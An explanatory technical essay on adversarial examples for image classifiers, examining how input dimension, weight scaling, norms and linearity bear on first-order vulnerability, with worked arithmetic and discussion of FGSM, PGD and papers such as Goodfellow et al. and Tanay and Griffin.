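# Input dimension and first-order adversarial vulnerability

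## Adversarial perturbations, norms and input dimension

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that an attacker chooses to make a classifier give a wrong or different label. In the best-known cases, the attacker shifts the colour values of a photograph by amounts too small to see, and a network that labelled the original correctly labels the altered copy as something else, often with high confidence. Researchers have known about the problem for more than a decade but have not solved it. Networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026).

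*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave an early explanation of adversarial vulnerability. An image consists of thousands of numbers, and tiny changes to each that all push the output the same way can add up to a large change in the output. On this account, the vulnerability is partly due to the number of input values, which is called the input dimension and usually written d.

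### Scores, margins and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes d numbers and returns one score for each class. The predicted label is the class with the highest score. For a greyscale image, the d numbers are the brightness values of the pixels. A colour image has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), so d is three times the number of pixels.

The simplest score is linear and has the form w·x + b, where x is the list of input values, w is a list of weights of the same length, w·x is the sum of the products of matching entries, and b is a constant. Lecture slides from Stanford CS231n (2025), a course on computer vision, give an example with an image of four pixels whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The cat score has weights 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and constant 1.1, so it is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 + 1.1 = −96.8. The dog score uses different weights and is much higher, at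 437.9.

The margin is the highest score minus the second highest. If cat and dog were the only classes, the margin here would be 534.7. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two scores tie, and for linear scores it is flat. How far an attacker must move an input to reach the boundary depends on the margin relative to how fast the scores change as the input moves. A large margin alone doesn't mean the input is far from the boundary, because doubling every weight and constant doubles the margin without moving the boundary.

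The input gradient, the vector of derivatives of a score or of the loss with respect to each input value, measures that speed. For a linear score, the gradient is w for every input, so raising the fourth pixel by 1 adds 2.0 to the cat score of the toy image or any other. In a neural network, the gradient varies with the input and gives only a local approximation. A small perturbation δ changes the score by roughly the dot product of the gradient and δ. First-order vulnerability is the part of a model's sensitivity to small perturbations that this approximation captures.

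The loss is a number that measures how badly the classifier does on one example. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1 and takes minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. A probability of 0.9 on the correct class gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, whereas most attacks change the input to raise it.

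### How large is a small change?

Three norms are in common use. The L1 norm of a vector is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, the L2 norm is its Euclidean length, and the L-infinity norm is its largest absolute value. For the perturbation (1, −2, 2), the L1 norm is 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, the L2 norm is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3, and the L-infinity norm is 2. A fourth measure, the mean squared error (MSE), is the squared L2 norm divided by the input dimension d, here 9/3 = 3. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) uses the MSE to compare attacks on images of different sizes.

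A per-pixel budget ε bounds the L-infinity norm of the perturbation, so no input value may change by more than ε. The budget applies separately to each of a colour pixel's three values. An 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which software usually divides by 255 to give a range from 0 to 1. A budget of 1/255 therefore lets every value change by one step, the smallest change the file can record. Goodfellow and colleagues motivated the budget by this precision. The camera or file discards any difference smaller than one step, so there is no good reason for a classifier to treat two inputs differently when every value differs by less than that. Tests often use larger budgets. Salvatore and colleagues give 8/255 as the most common budget for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

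A sign perturbation moves every input value by the full budget ε, in the direction of the sign of its weight or gradient, or in the opposite direction to lower a score. On a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 1/255, it has an L-infinity norm of 0.004, an L2 norm of 0.22 and an L1 norm of 12. Whether a perturbation is small therefore depends on the norm. The difference widens with input dimension, because for a fixed ε the L2 and L1 norms grow with d while the L-infinity norm stays at ε.

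### Three things called dimension

The word "dimension" has at least three meanings in this literature, and arguments go wrong when they slide from one to another.

The input dimension, d, is also called the ambient dimension. The intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which real data vary. Most settings of 3,072 colour values look like static, and only a small fraction look like photographs. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimated the intrinsic dimension of images from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. The ranges in the table below come from using between 3 and 20 neighbours.

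| Image set | One image | Input dimension d | Intrinsic dimension, estimated by Pope and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 7–13 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 13–26 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 26–43 |

The intrinsic dimensions in the right-hand column are rough estimates. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) uses a different method and estimates about 97 for MNIST, and about 30 after shrinking the digits to 12 × 12 pixels. So estimates for one data set can differ by a factor of ten, and resizing can change the intrinsic dimension along with d. Still, all these estimates are far below the number of input values.

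Pope and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the number of pixels while holding the number of freely varying inputs to the image generator fixed. They used a generative model with 128 such inputs to produce pictures of two dog breeds, then resized the pictures to between 16 and 256 pixels a side by simple pixel copying. Networks needed about the same number of training images to reach a given test error at every size. Extra pixels therefore appeared nearly harmless to ordinary accuracy, but this result leaves open how they affect vulnerability to adversarial perturbations.

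The third meaning is the width of the network, the number of units in a layer. When Goodfellow and colleagues enlarged an MNIST network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer, d stayed at 784. Width may have its own effect on vulnerability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that networks need considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images. An experiment that enlarges the network along with the image may therefore confound the effect of width with that of d.

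### Inside the network

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then usually applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

Before training, a network's weights are random. If they are too large, the signal explodes as it passes through the layers, and if they are too small, it dies out. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) worked out the right scale for ReLU networks in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*. A sum over n inputs with independent, zero-mean weights has a variance of n times the weight variance times the mean square of an input. The ReLU keeps half of the mean square on average, so n times the weight variance must equal 2 for the signal to hold its size from layer to layer. This rule, called He initialisation, gives the weights mean zero and variance 2/n, so a neuron with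 more inputs starts with smaller individual weights. A 30-layer network trained successfully with this rule but stalled with the earlier rule of 1/n. He initialisation is still the default for ReLU networks in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026).

Weight decay is a penalty on the squared L2 norm of the weights. It shrinks each weight slightly at every training step, so a weight stays large only if the gradient of the data loss keeps offsetting the shrinkage.

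*Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced batch normalisation, which standardises the values inside a network. During training, the method takes each neuron's values over a mini-batch (a small group of examples), subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. At test time it uses fixed averages instead of the mini-batch statistics. Multiplying the weights just before this step by ten does not change the output in training, because the division cancels the increase. Weight decay on those weights therefore does not shrink the network's output in the straightforward way it shrinks a linear score.

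Most image networks use convolution in their early layers. A convolutional neuron takes a weighted sum over a small patch of the image, using the same weights at every position. A 3 × 3 patch of a colour image has 27 input values, regardless of the image's size. Computing the sum only at every second position (a stride of 2) halves the output's height and width. Pooling also shrinks the image, by replacing each block of neighbouring values with their average or maximum.

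### Attacking and defending

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack. With a per-pixel budget of ε, it starts at a random point within that budget around the image. At each step, it computes the gradient of the loss, moves every input value by a small amount in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clips any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of size ε from the original image, so its perturbation is ε times the sign of the gradient.

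Mądry and colleagues tested how much PGD misses by restarting it from 100,000 random points around the same image. The final losses fell in a narrow band with no extreme outliers, and the researchers conjectured that other attacks relying only on gradients would not do much better. The result is good evidence for this but does not guarantee it. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Since nobody can check every perturbation, measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and a stronger attack can lower it.

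Adversarial training defends a model by using an attack such as PGD during training to perturb the images and raise the loss, then adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Goodfellow and colleagues did this on MNIST with the one-step attack, and the error rate under sign perturbations of a very large size, 0.25, fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD, also with L-infinity limits on the perturbations, and reached more than 89% accuracy under attack on MNIST but only 46% on CIFAR-10.

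Adversarial training and weight decay both discourage large weights, but they apply the penalty at different points. In the two-class linear case that Goodfellow and colleagues analysed, adversarial training subtracts the attacker's gain from the score before computing the loss, so the penalty fades once the model classifies an example by a wide enough margin. Weight decay adds its penalty directly to the loss, where it remains whatever the margin. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) describes the difference geometrically, with adversarial training shifting the data relative to the loss and weight decay rescaling the loss.

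### Vulnerability and damage

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) defines adversarial vulnerability as the probability that some perturbation within the budget changes the label of an input drawn from the data. It defines adversarial damage as the average increase in loss under attack.

A two-class linear classifier shows that damage depends on the scale of the scores, while vulnerability does not. The score s is positive when the label is right, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−s)). If an attack lowers the score of one image from 3 to 1, the label stays right, so this image adds nothing to vulnerability, but its loss rises from 0.05 to 0.31. If the same attack lowers the score of a second image from 1 to −1, the label flips and the loss rises by 1. Multiplying all the weights and the constant by ten changes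 no label, before or after the attack, but the second image's score now falls from 10 to −10 and its loss rises by 10.

If we measure damage by counting errors instead, it becomes the drop in accuracy. This can still differ from vulnerability, because an attack that moves an image from one wrong class to another counts towards vulnerability but doesn't reduce accuracy. The accuracy drop is therefore a lower bound on vulnerability, and the two are equal when the classifier makes no mistakes before the attack. The choice of measure matters in practice because theorems about gradients apply most directly to damage, while users mostly care about labels. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw test error keep falling during training while the cross-entropy loss on the same test images rose.

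Definitions of a successful attack also vary slightly. Some require the new label to differ from the old one, while others require it to be wrong. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that the two versions are nearly the same for an accurate classifier and small perturbations. They leave open whether the effect of input dimension comes mainly from the geometry of the data or from the design of the networks. The question here is whether, and why, a classifier becomes easier to fool when an image gets more pixels but each value may still change by only ε.

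## The argument that many small changes add up

Adding a perturbation δ to an image changes a linear score w·x + b by exactly w·δ, regardless of the image. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the largest change an attacker can make to the score, when each pixel can change by at most ε, depends on the number of inputs.

### The best perturbation within the budget

The change w·δ is a sum of d products wᵢδᵢ, one for each input value. The budget limits each δᵢ separately, so the attacker can make every product as large as possible without giving anything up elsewhere. That gives a chain of inequalities:

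w·δ = Σ wᵢδᵢ ≤ Σ |wᵢ||δᵢ| ≤ ε Σ |wᵢ| = ε‖w‖₁

Here ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of the weights. The sign perturbation δ = ε·sign(w) turns both inequalities into equalities, because every δᵢ then has size ε and the same sign as its weight. So no perturbation within the budget does better, and any that does equally well can differ only at inputs whose weight is zero. To push the score down instead, the attacker reverses every sign and gets a change of −ε‖w‖₁. (The 2014 paper prints the perturbation as sign(w), without the ε, but its result includes the factor.)

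The four-pixel cat score from earlier has weights 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0. If each pixel may move by one step on the 0–255 scale, the perturbation that raises the score most is (1, −1, 1, 1). With only four terms to add, the increase is 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 2.0 = 2.8, which is small compared with a score of −96.8.

If m is the average absolute weight, ‖w‖₁/d, the largest shift is εmd. With ε = 1/255 and m = 0.05, this is about 0.15 for an MNIST digit (d = 784) and about 29.5 for an ImageNet photograph (d = 150,528). If a two-class classifier gives an image a score of 3, the correct class has a probability of 0.95. Lowering the score by 0.15 reduces that probability to about 0.945, while lowering it by 29.5 reduces it to about three in a trillion, even though no pixel value has changed by more than 1/255.

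The same formula gives the smallest budget that can change a label. For a two-class linear classifier, the attacker reaches the decision boundary when ε‖w‖₁ equals |w·x + b|, so this budget is |w·x + b|/‖w‖₁. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses a sign perturbation of twice this size, which negates the score. With more than two classes, the attacker tries to change the difference between two scores. That difference is also linear, so the relevant L1 norm is that of the difference between the two weight vectors.

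### Why random noise does so little

Suppose each pixel value still moves by ε, but a fair coin decides whether it moves up or down. The expected change in the score is zero. Each term wᵢδᵢ has variance ε²wᵢ², and the variances of independent terms add up, so the standard deviation of the total is ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the L2 norm of w. The attacker changes the score by ε‖w‖₁. The table compares the two when every weight is 0.05 or −0.05 and ε = 1/255.

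| Image set | d | Shift from the sign perturbation | Typical shift from random signs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.15 | 0.0055 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.60 | 0.011 | 55 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 29.5 | 0.076 | 388 |

By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, the chance that random signs produce even a tenth of the attacker's shift at ImageNet size is below 1 in 10³²⁶. Stronger noise doesn't help much, because each pixel value would have to move by about 1.5 for the typical shift to reach 29.5, and a pixel's whole range is only 1.

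The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ lies between 1 and √d. The lower bound holds because squaring the sum of the |wᵢ| gives all the squares wᵢ² plus cross terms that are never negative. The upper bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The ratio equals √d when all the weights have the same size, as in the table, and 1 when only one weight is non-zero. With a single non-zero weight, noise and attack move the score by the same amount, because only one pixel affects it.

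The argument also fails when the weights are sparse. If k weights have size a and all the others are zero, the attacker's shift is εka, and adding more pixels with zero weight leaves it unchanged. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reports that repeatedly removing weights from linear MNIST classifiers made them more robust to L-infinity attacks. Against L2 attacks, the sparser classifiers did about as well as the dense ones or slightly worse. This fits the formulas, because deleting many small weights reduces the L1 norm a lot and the L2 norm very little. Training against L-infinity attacks also encourages sparsity. In a linear model it amounts to shrinking ‖w‖₁, which is known to drive weights to zero, as *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) points out.

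When the L2 norm measures the perturbation, the gap between noise and attack no longer depends on how evenly the weights are spread. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that random noise must typically be about √d times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation to change a linear classifier's label, because only about 1/√d of the noise's length lies along the weight vector w. Their result extends to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary curves little enough. If an attacker can choose any perturbation within a random k-dimensional subspace, the factor becomes √(d/k), so an attacker confined to 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as the shortest one. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi (2018) obtained the √d factor for several other kinds of noise, including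 uniform noise within an L-infinity budget, assuming the weights are random.

The gap between the random noise and the adversarial perturbation needed to fool a classifier can grow with the input dimension d even if attacks get no easier, because random noise can become less harmful. In a worked example in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), an attacker needs a perturbation of L2 length 0.1 at every d, while random noise must be at least 15 times as long at d = 2,500. But an L2 length of 0.1 spread evenly over 2,500 pixels changes each pixel by only 0.002, and the change per pixel shrinks as pixels are added. The same classifier therefore gets easier to attack as d grows if the attacker's budget is set per pixel.

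### The premises

The step from "the shift is εmd" to "more inputs make a classifier more vulnerable" takes four premises.

1. The per-pixel budget ε does not depend on d. An 8-bit file has the same smallest step at any image size.
2. The average absolute weight m does not shrink as d grows.
3. The margin does not grow as fast as the shift. A shift of 29.5 changes no labels if the typical margin is 300.
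4. A deep network is close to linear over the distance the attacker moves the input.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that the shift grows in proportion to d, and premise 3 implies that it can exceed the margin as d increases. Premise 4 extends the conclusion from linear classifiers to networks.

Premise 2 is stronger than the argument needs. The shift εmd grows with d even if m shrinks, as long as m shrinks more slowly than 1/d. This matters because, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues objected, a layer's typical weights do shrink, like 1/√d, so the shift grows like √d instead of d.

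Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, give an example in which a model is vulnerable even though its weights shrink as the number of inputs grows. The task is to predict a number y, with variance 1, from d inputs. Each input is y/√d plus independent noise of variance 1/d. The predictor gives every input the weight 1/√d, and its mean squared error is 1/d, so accuracy improves as inputs are added. The L2 norm of the weights stays at 1, but their L1 norm is √d, so an attacker who can change each input by up to ε can shift the prediction by ε√d. At d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the typical error without an attack is 0.01, and the attacker can shift the prediction by 1, the standard deviation of y.

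The example is less alarming than it looks because its inputs also shrink as d grows. At d = 10,000 their typical size is about 0.014, so a budget of 0.01 is no longer small in comparison. Pixel values, by contrast, do not shrink when an image has more pixels. The example does show that high accuracy is compatible with a growing L1 norm.

The next section discusses premises 1 and 3, including the objection in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) that the clean score w·x grows along with the shift. The section on untrained networks covers tests of premise 2 at the start of training, and the section on undetermined input directions covers whether training corrects the weights afterwards. The section on how close inputs lie to a change of label covers premises 3 and 4 for random networks. The two sections on image-size experiments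 cover tests of the combined conclusion on trained networks. The rival account, based on the geometry of the data, needs neither premise 2 nor premise 4. Evidence on premise 4 in trained networks comes below because it bears directly on how the attack works.

### From linear scores to networks

A small perturbation δ changes a network's loss by roughly g·δ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The earlier derivation therefore applies with g in place of the weight vector w. The best perturbation within the per-pixel budget ε is ε·sign(g), which raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁ to first order.

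Other norms work the same way. By Hölder's inequality, |g·δ| ≤ ‖g‖_q‖δ‖_p whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1, and for every g there is a δ that makes the two sides equal. So the best attack with an Lp budget of ε raises the loss, to first order, by ε‖g‖_q. The Lq norm is the dual of the Lp norm. The entries of the best δ have the same signs as those of the gradient and sizes proportional to |gᵢ|^(q−1). The last column below gives the increase when every entry of the gradient has size m.

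| Budget on | Norm of the gradient that counts | Best perturbation | First-order increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | L1 | Move every value by ε | εmd |
| L2 | L2 | Move along the gradient | εm√d |
| L1 | L-infinity | Spend the whole budget on one value with the largest gradient | εm |

The same ε allows far less change in the lower rows than in the top row, so a claim that vulnerability grows with dimension is incomplete without the norm and a rule for how the budget changes with d.

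Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, tested whether small changes add up in trained networks. They limited a PGD attack to k randomly chosen input values out of d. If the effects add up as they do in a linear model, the attacker should get about k/d of the full shift, and the success rate should depend only on ε·k/d. For L-infinity attacks on an ImageNet network, the success curves for different k nearly coincided once ε was rescaled by k/d. The same held for smaller networks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. For L2 attacks, the matching factor was √(k/d), again as the dual-norm formula predicts. The attack became much weaker only when k fell below about a tenth of the inputs.

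This is good evidence that small changes add up in real networks. It does not settle whether larger images make networks more vulnerable, because the network, its weights and its margins stayed the same throughout. An image with ten times as many pixels needs a different network, whose gradient entries may be smaller.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues used the derivation to create the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack described earlier, which perturbs the input by ε·sign(g). FGSM requires one backward pass through the network, whereas the earlier attack by Szegedy and colleagues solved a computationally demanding optimisation problem for each image.

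For a two-class linear classifier, FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget. When the correct class is the positive one, the gradient of the loss is a negative multiple of w, so its signs are the signs of −w. The first-order estimate of the damage can still be badly off, because the loss is a curved function of the score. For the earlier image with a score of 3, lowering the score by 29.5 raises the loss by about 26.5, but the first-order estimate is 1.4. The estimate is so low because the loss is almost flat at the starting point, where the classifier is confident.

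In the 2014 experiments, FGSM with ε = 0.25 gave a softmax classifier, which has linear scores, an error rate of 99.9% on MNIST. The 89.4% error rate mentioned earlier came from a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums. Its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6%. On CIFAR-10 images rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5, a convolutional maxout network reached 87.15% error with ε = 0.1. A linear classifier that only had to tell 3s from 7s went from 1.6% error to 99%. The MNIST budget is about 64 of the 255 grey steps, and the changes are easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits.

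As a control, they also trained maxout networks on images in which every pixel moved by ε up or down at random, and FGSM still caused 86.2% error. With noise uniform between −ε and ε, the error was 90.4%. Training on random perturbations of the full permitted size therefore gave almost no protection, as one would expect if such noise rarely changes the score much.

None of these experiments varied d alone. MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in input dimension, but the two tests also used different images, networks, preprocessing and budgets, so comparing 89.4% with 87.15% does not show the effect of dimension. The results show that an attack built on the linear argument works, but they would look much the same if vulnerability did not depend on the number of pixels.

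FGSM is no longer a serious test of robustness. The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) strongly discouraged using it for attack or defence, because it works well only if the gradient at a point predicts what the network does nearby. PGD is now the de facto standard for adversarial training, according to *FastAT Benchmark* (2026). Ordinary networks do even worse against stronger attacks than the 2014 figures suggest. Salvatore and colleagues give the example of a CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% robust accuracy when each pixel can change by up to 8/255.

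### How close to linear are trained networks?

Goodfellow and colleagues supported premise 4 partly by pointing out that engineers choose units such as ReLUs because nearly linear networks are easier to train. They also moved one MNIST digit along the FGSM direction and recorded a maxout network's ten class scores. The scores changed linearly over long stretches, and the network kept giving the wrong label over a wide range of ε. They then attacked a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near a stored pattern. It misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%. This supports the link between linearity and confident mistakes, though radial basis function networks were also much worse classifiers.

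*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind the linear explanation more directly. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many small regions of the input space, and the paper introduced a method that finds every point where a straight line crosses from one region to the next. An image and its FGSM counterpart lay in different regions, and the line between them crossed more regions than lines in random directions did. The paper concludes that these results falsify the assumption.

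That conclusion seems too strong. Premise 4 requires only that the slope between the image and its adversarial copy stay roughly what it was at the start, not that both lie in the same region. A line can cross hundreds of regions whose slopes barely differ, so the number of crossings does not measure how much the slope changed. The count does rule out the simplest version of the argument, in which the network is a single linear function over the whole step.

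Recent measurements of decision boundaries also find curvature in the directions attacks take. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched around CIFAR-10 test images for mutually perpendicular directions in which the boundary is close. The boundary curved more within the subspaces spanned by these directions than within random ones, and adversarial training made it flatter. However, its distance from the image grew only slowly as they added directions, up to 50. The linear view predicts something like this, since any direction with a large enough component along the gradient should reach the boundary. Premise 4 also concerns how the score changes on the way to the boundary, which is not quite the same as the boundary's curvature.

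Premise 4 can fail completely in networks trained against FGSM. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a CIFAR-10 network this way at a budget of 8/255. Within a single epoch (one pass through the training images), accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5%, though the network still resisted FGSM. Pan then repeated the training, saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, the cosine between the FGSM direction and the PGD direction dropped from 0.82 to 0.00. The two directions had become perpendicular, so the gradient at the image no longer pointed towards the perturbations that caused misclassification.

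Because of failures like these, a small gradient doesn't prove that a network is robust. If ε‖g‖₁ is large and the network is roughly linear over the step, the network is easy to attack. If ε‖g‖₁ is small, the network may be robust, or training may have shrunk the gradient without removing the vulnerability, and only a multi-step attack can show which is true. This problem is rare in networks with ordinary training, because a one-step attack usually does enough damage to expose their vulnerability.

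## What is held fixed when the dimension grows

If an attacker can change each of d input coordinates by at most ε, the largest shift in a linear score is εmd, where m is the average absolute weight. This shift need not grow in proportion to d, because m may also change with d. The claim that vulnerability grows with dimension therefore has no definite meaning until we specify how the weights, the clean scores and the budget ε scale with d.

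### Three ways for the weights to scale

Suppose the budget stays at 1/255 per value and only the weights change with d.

If m stays constant, as in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, the shift grows in proportion to d.

If m shrinks like 1/√d, the shift grows like √d. He initialisation gives networks roughly this scaling at the start of training. For example, Gaussian weights with mean zero and variance 1/d have an average absolute value of √(2/π)/√d, or about 0.80/√d, so the shift is about 0.80ε√d. This is 0.09 for an MNIST digit (d = 784) and 1.21 for an ImageNet photograph (d = 150,528). The photograph has 192 times as many input values, but the shift is only 14 times as large.

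If m shrinks like 1/d, the shift doesn't grow with d. The average brightness of an image is such a score, with d weights of 1/d each. Raising every value by ε raises the average by ε, whatever the size of the image. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that average-pooling layers have such weights too.

The table shows the shift in all three cases, starting from the same typical weight (0.0285) at d = 784.

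| d | m constant | m shrinks like 1/√d | m shrinks like 1/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 3,072 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 150,528 | 16.8 | 1.21 | 0.09 |

Nothing in the formula says which case a trained classifier falls into.

### The objection that the clean score grows too

Tanay and Griffin objected that when the shift w·δ grows in proportion to the dimension d, the clean score w·x does too, provided that the distributions of weights and pixel values stay the same. The ratio of the two is then constant, so a larger image is no easier to attack.

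They tested this by training linear support vector machines (SVMs) to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. A linear SVM looks for the flat boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin. One SVM used the original 28 × 28 MNIST images, and the other used the same digits enlarged to 200 × 200 by linear interpolation, which multiplies d by 51. Interpolated pixels contain no new information, so they added random noise of up to 0.05 to every pixel in both sets to increase variability. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%, and their weights, displayed as images, looked alike.

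The attack moved each digit along the weight vector, which is the best direction under an L2 budget. To fool the SVM on 99% of the test digits, it needed an L2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Measured by L2 length, the large-image SVM is almost seven times as robust, but its images have 51 times as many pixels. Dividing each length by √d gives a root-mean-square change per pixel of 0.164 at 28 × 28 and 0.155 at 200 × 200, or about 42 and 40 steps on the 0–255 scale. The change needed per pixel therefore fell by only 6%. It would have fallen by a factor of 51 if the SVM's margin and the size of its individual weights had stayed the same.

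Tanay and Griffin concluded that high-dimensional problems are not necessarily more prone to adversarial examples. They also noted that people can easily see perturbations of this size, unlike those that fool deep networks on ImageNet. Image size cannot explain the difference, they argued, because enlarging the digits did not make the perturbations any less visible.

### When the clean score keeps pace

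The objection depends on how well the weights line up with the image. Let r be the root-mean-square pixel value, so that ‖x‖₂ = r√d, and suppose all the weights have size m, so that ‖w‖₂ = m√d. If θ is the angle between w and x, then

clean score = w·x = ‖w‖₂‖x‖₂ cos θ = mrd cos θ

attack = ε‖w‖₁ = εmd

attack ÷ clean score = ε / (r cos θ)

Both m and d have cancelled out. The ratio stays constant if cos θ does, and it grows if cos θ shrinks as the image gets larger. (For a classifier with a constant b, the relevant quantity is w·x + b, because b can cancel a large score that both classes share.)

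Tanay and Griffin also give an artificial example in which the alignment is perfect. Images of 100 × 100 pixels have random noise in the left half, while the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear SVM trained on these images gives the left half weights near zero and the right half nearly equal weights. If each of these 5,000 right-half weights is m, the black class scores 0 and the white class scores 5,000m. The boundary lies halfway between them, so the margin is 2,500m. A sign perturbation with ε = 1/255 shifts the score by about 20m, less than 1% of the margin. At 1,000 × 1,000 pixels, the shift and the margin would both be 100 times as large, so the percentage would be the same. To change the label, the attacker must turn the right half grey, which would leave a person unsure of the class too.

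Now suppose that the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image. The terms wᵢxᵢ then mostly cancel, so the clean score is typically about mr√d and cos θ is about 1/√d. The attacker chooses the sign of each change so that none of the changes cancel, and the attack still shifts the score by εmd. The ratio of this shift to the clean score therefore grows like √d.

With the Gaussian weights from earlier, which have variance 1/d, the clean score has a standard deviation of r at every image size. If r is 0.5, the attacker's shift at ε = 1/255 is 18% of that standard deviation for an MNIST-sized input and 2.4 times it for an ImageNet-sized one. The shift equals the standard deviation at about d = 25,500, the size of a colour image 92 pixels square.

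Tanay and Griffin's condition is therefore not quite sufficient. It fixes the distributions of the weights and pixel values, but w·x also depends on which weight multiplies which pixel. Randomly shuffling weights that average zero across the image changes neither their distribution nor the attacker's shift, but a clean score that grew like d before the shuffle grows like √d after it.

Their results show that training can produce either well-aligned or poorly aligned weights. In a further experiment on the 28 × 28 digits, they trained SVMs with seven strengths of regularisation, the penalty that keeps weights small. They compared each weight vector with the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, which is the direction in which the class averages are furthest apart. With the strongest regularisation, the angle between the two was about 4°, and the weights looked like a blurred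 digit. With weak regularisation, the angle reached about 83°, and the weights looked like random noise. The class averages are then about an eighth as far from the boundary as under the strongest regularisation (cos 83° is roughly an eighth), so a much smaller L2 perturbation can cross it.

The SVMs in the image-size experiment belong near the well-aligned end. Their weights resembled the average 3 minus the average 7, and Tanay and Griffin mention that less regularisation would have given a lower error rate. So the experiment confirms the objection where its condition holds, but it doesn't test a classifier with noise-like weights, where the calculation above predicts growth. A trained classifier may also combine a smooth component that separates the classes with a noise-like component that hardly affects scores on clean inputs but adds to the L1 norm.

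### Copying pixels

Extra pixels need not add any vulnerability. An exact calculation shows this for the case where each pixel is replaced by a b × b block of identical copies, so that d becomes b²d, and each copy gets the original pixel's weights divided by b².

- The score stays the same, because b² copies with weight wᵢ/b² contribute wᵢxᵢ in total.
- The L1 norm of the weights stays the same, because each block contributes b² × |wᵢ|/b² = |wᵢ|.
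- The L2 norm falls by a factor of b, because each block contributes b² × (wᵢ/b²)² = wᵢ²/b² to its square.

The four-pixel cat classifier from earlier has weights 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0. With b = 2, it becomes a 16-pixel classifier with four copies each of 0.05, −0.125, 0.025 and 0.5. This is the case in which the typical weight shrinks like 1/d. The toy image still scores −96.8. The L1 norm is still 2.8, so an attacker who can move each pixel by one step still gains 2.8. The L2 norm falls from 2.07 to 1.04, so an attacker with a fixed L2 budget gains half as much.

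No other way of dividing the weights does better against a per-pixel attack. To keep the score of every copied image unchanged, the weights in each block must add up to the original weight, so their absolute values add up to at least its absolute value. For example, the weights 10, −10, 0.1 and 0.1 also sum to 0.2, so they give the same scores on copied images, but their L1 norm is 20.2 instead of 0.2. Copying pixels therefore never makes a given linear function harder to attack per pixel, and it makes the function easier to attack if training produces a division with a larger L1 norm.

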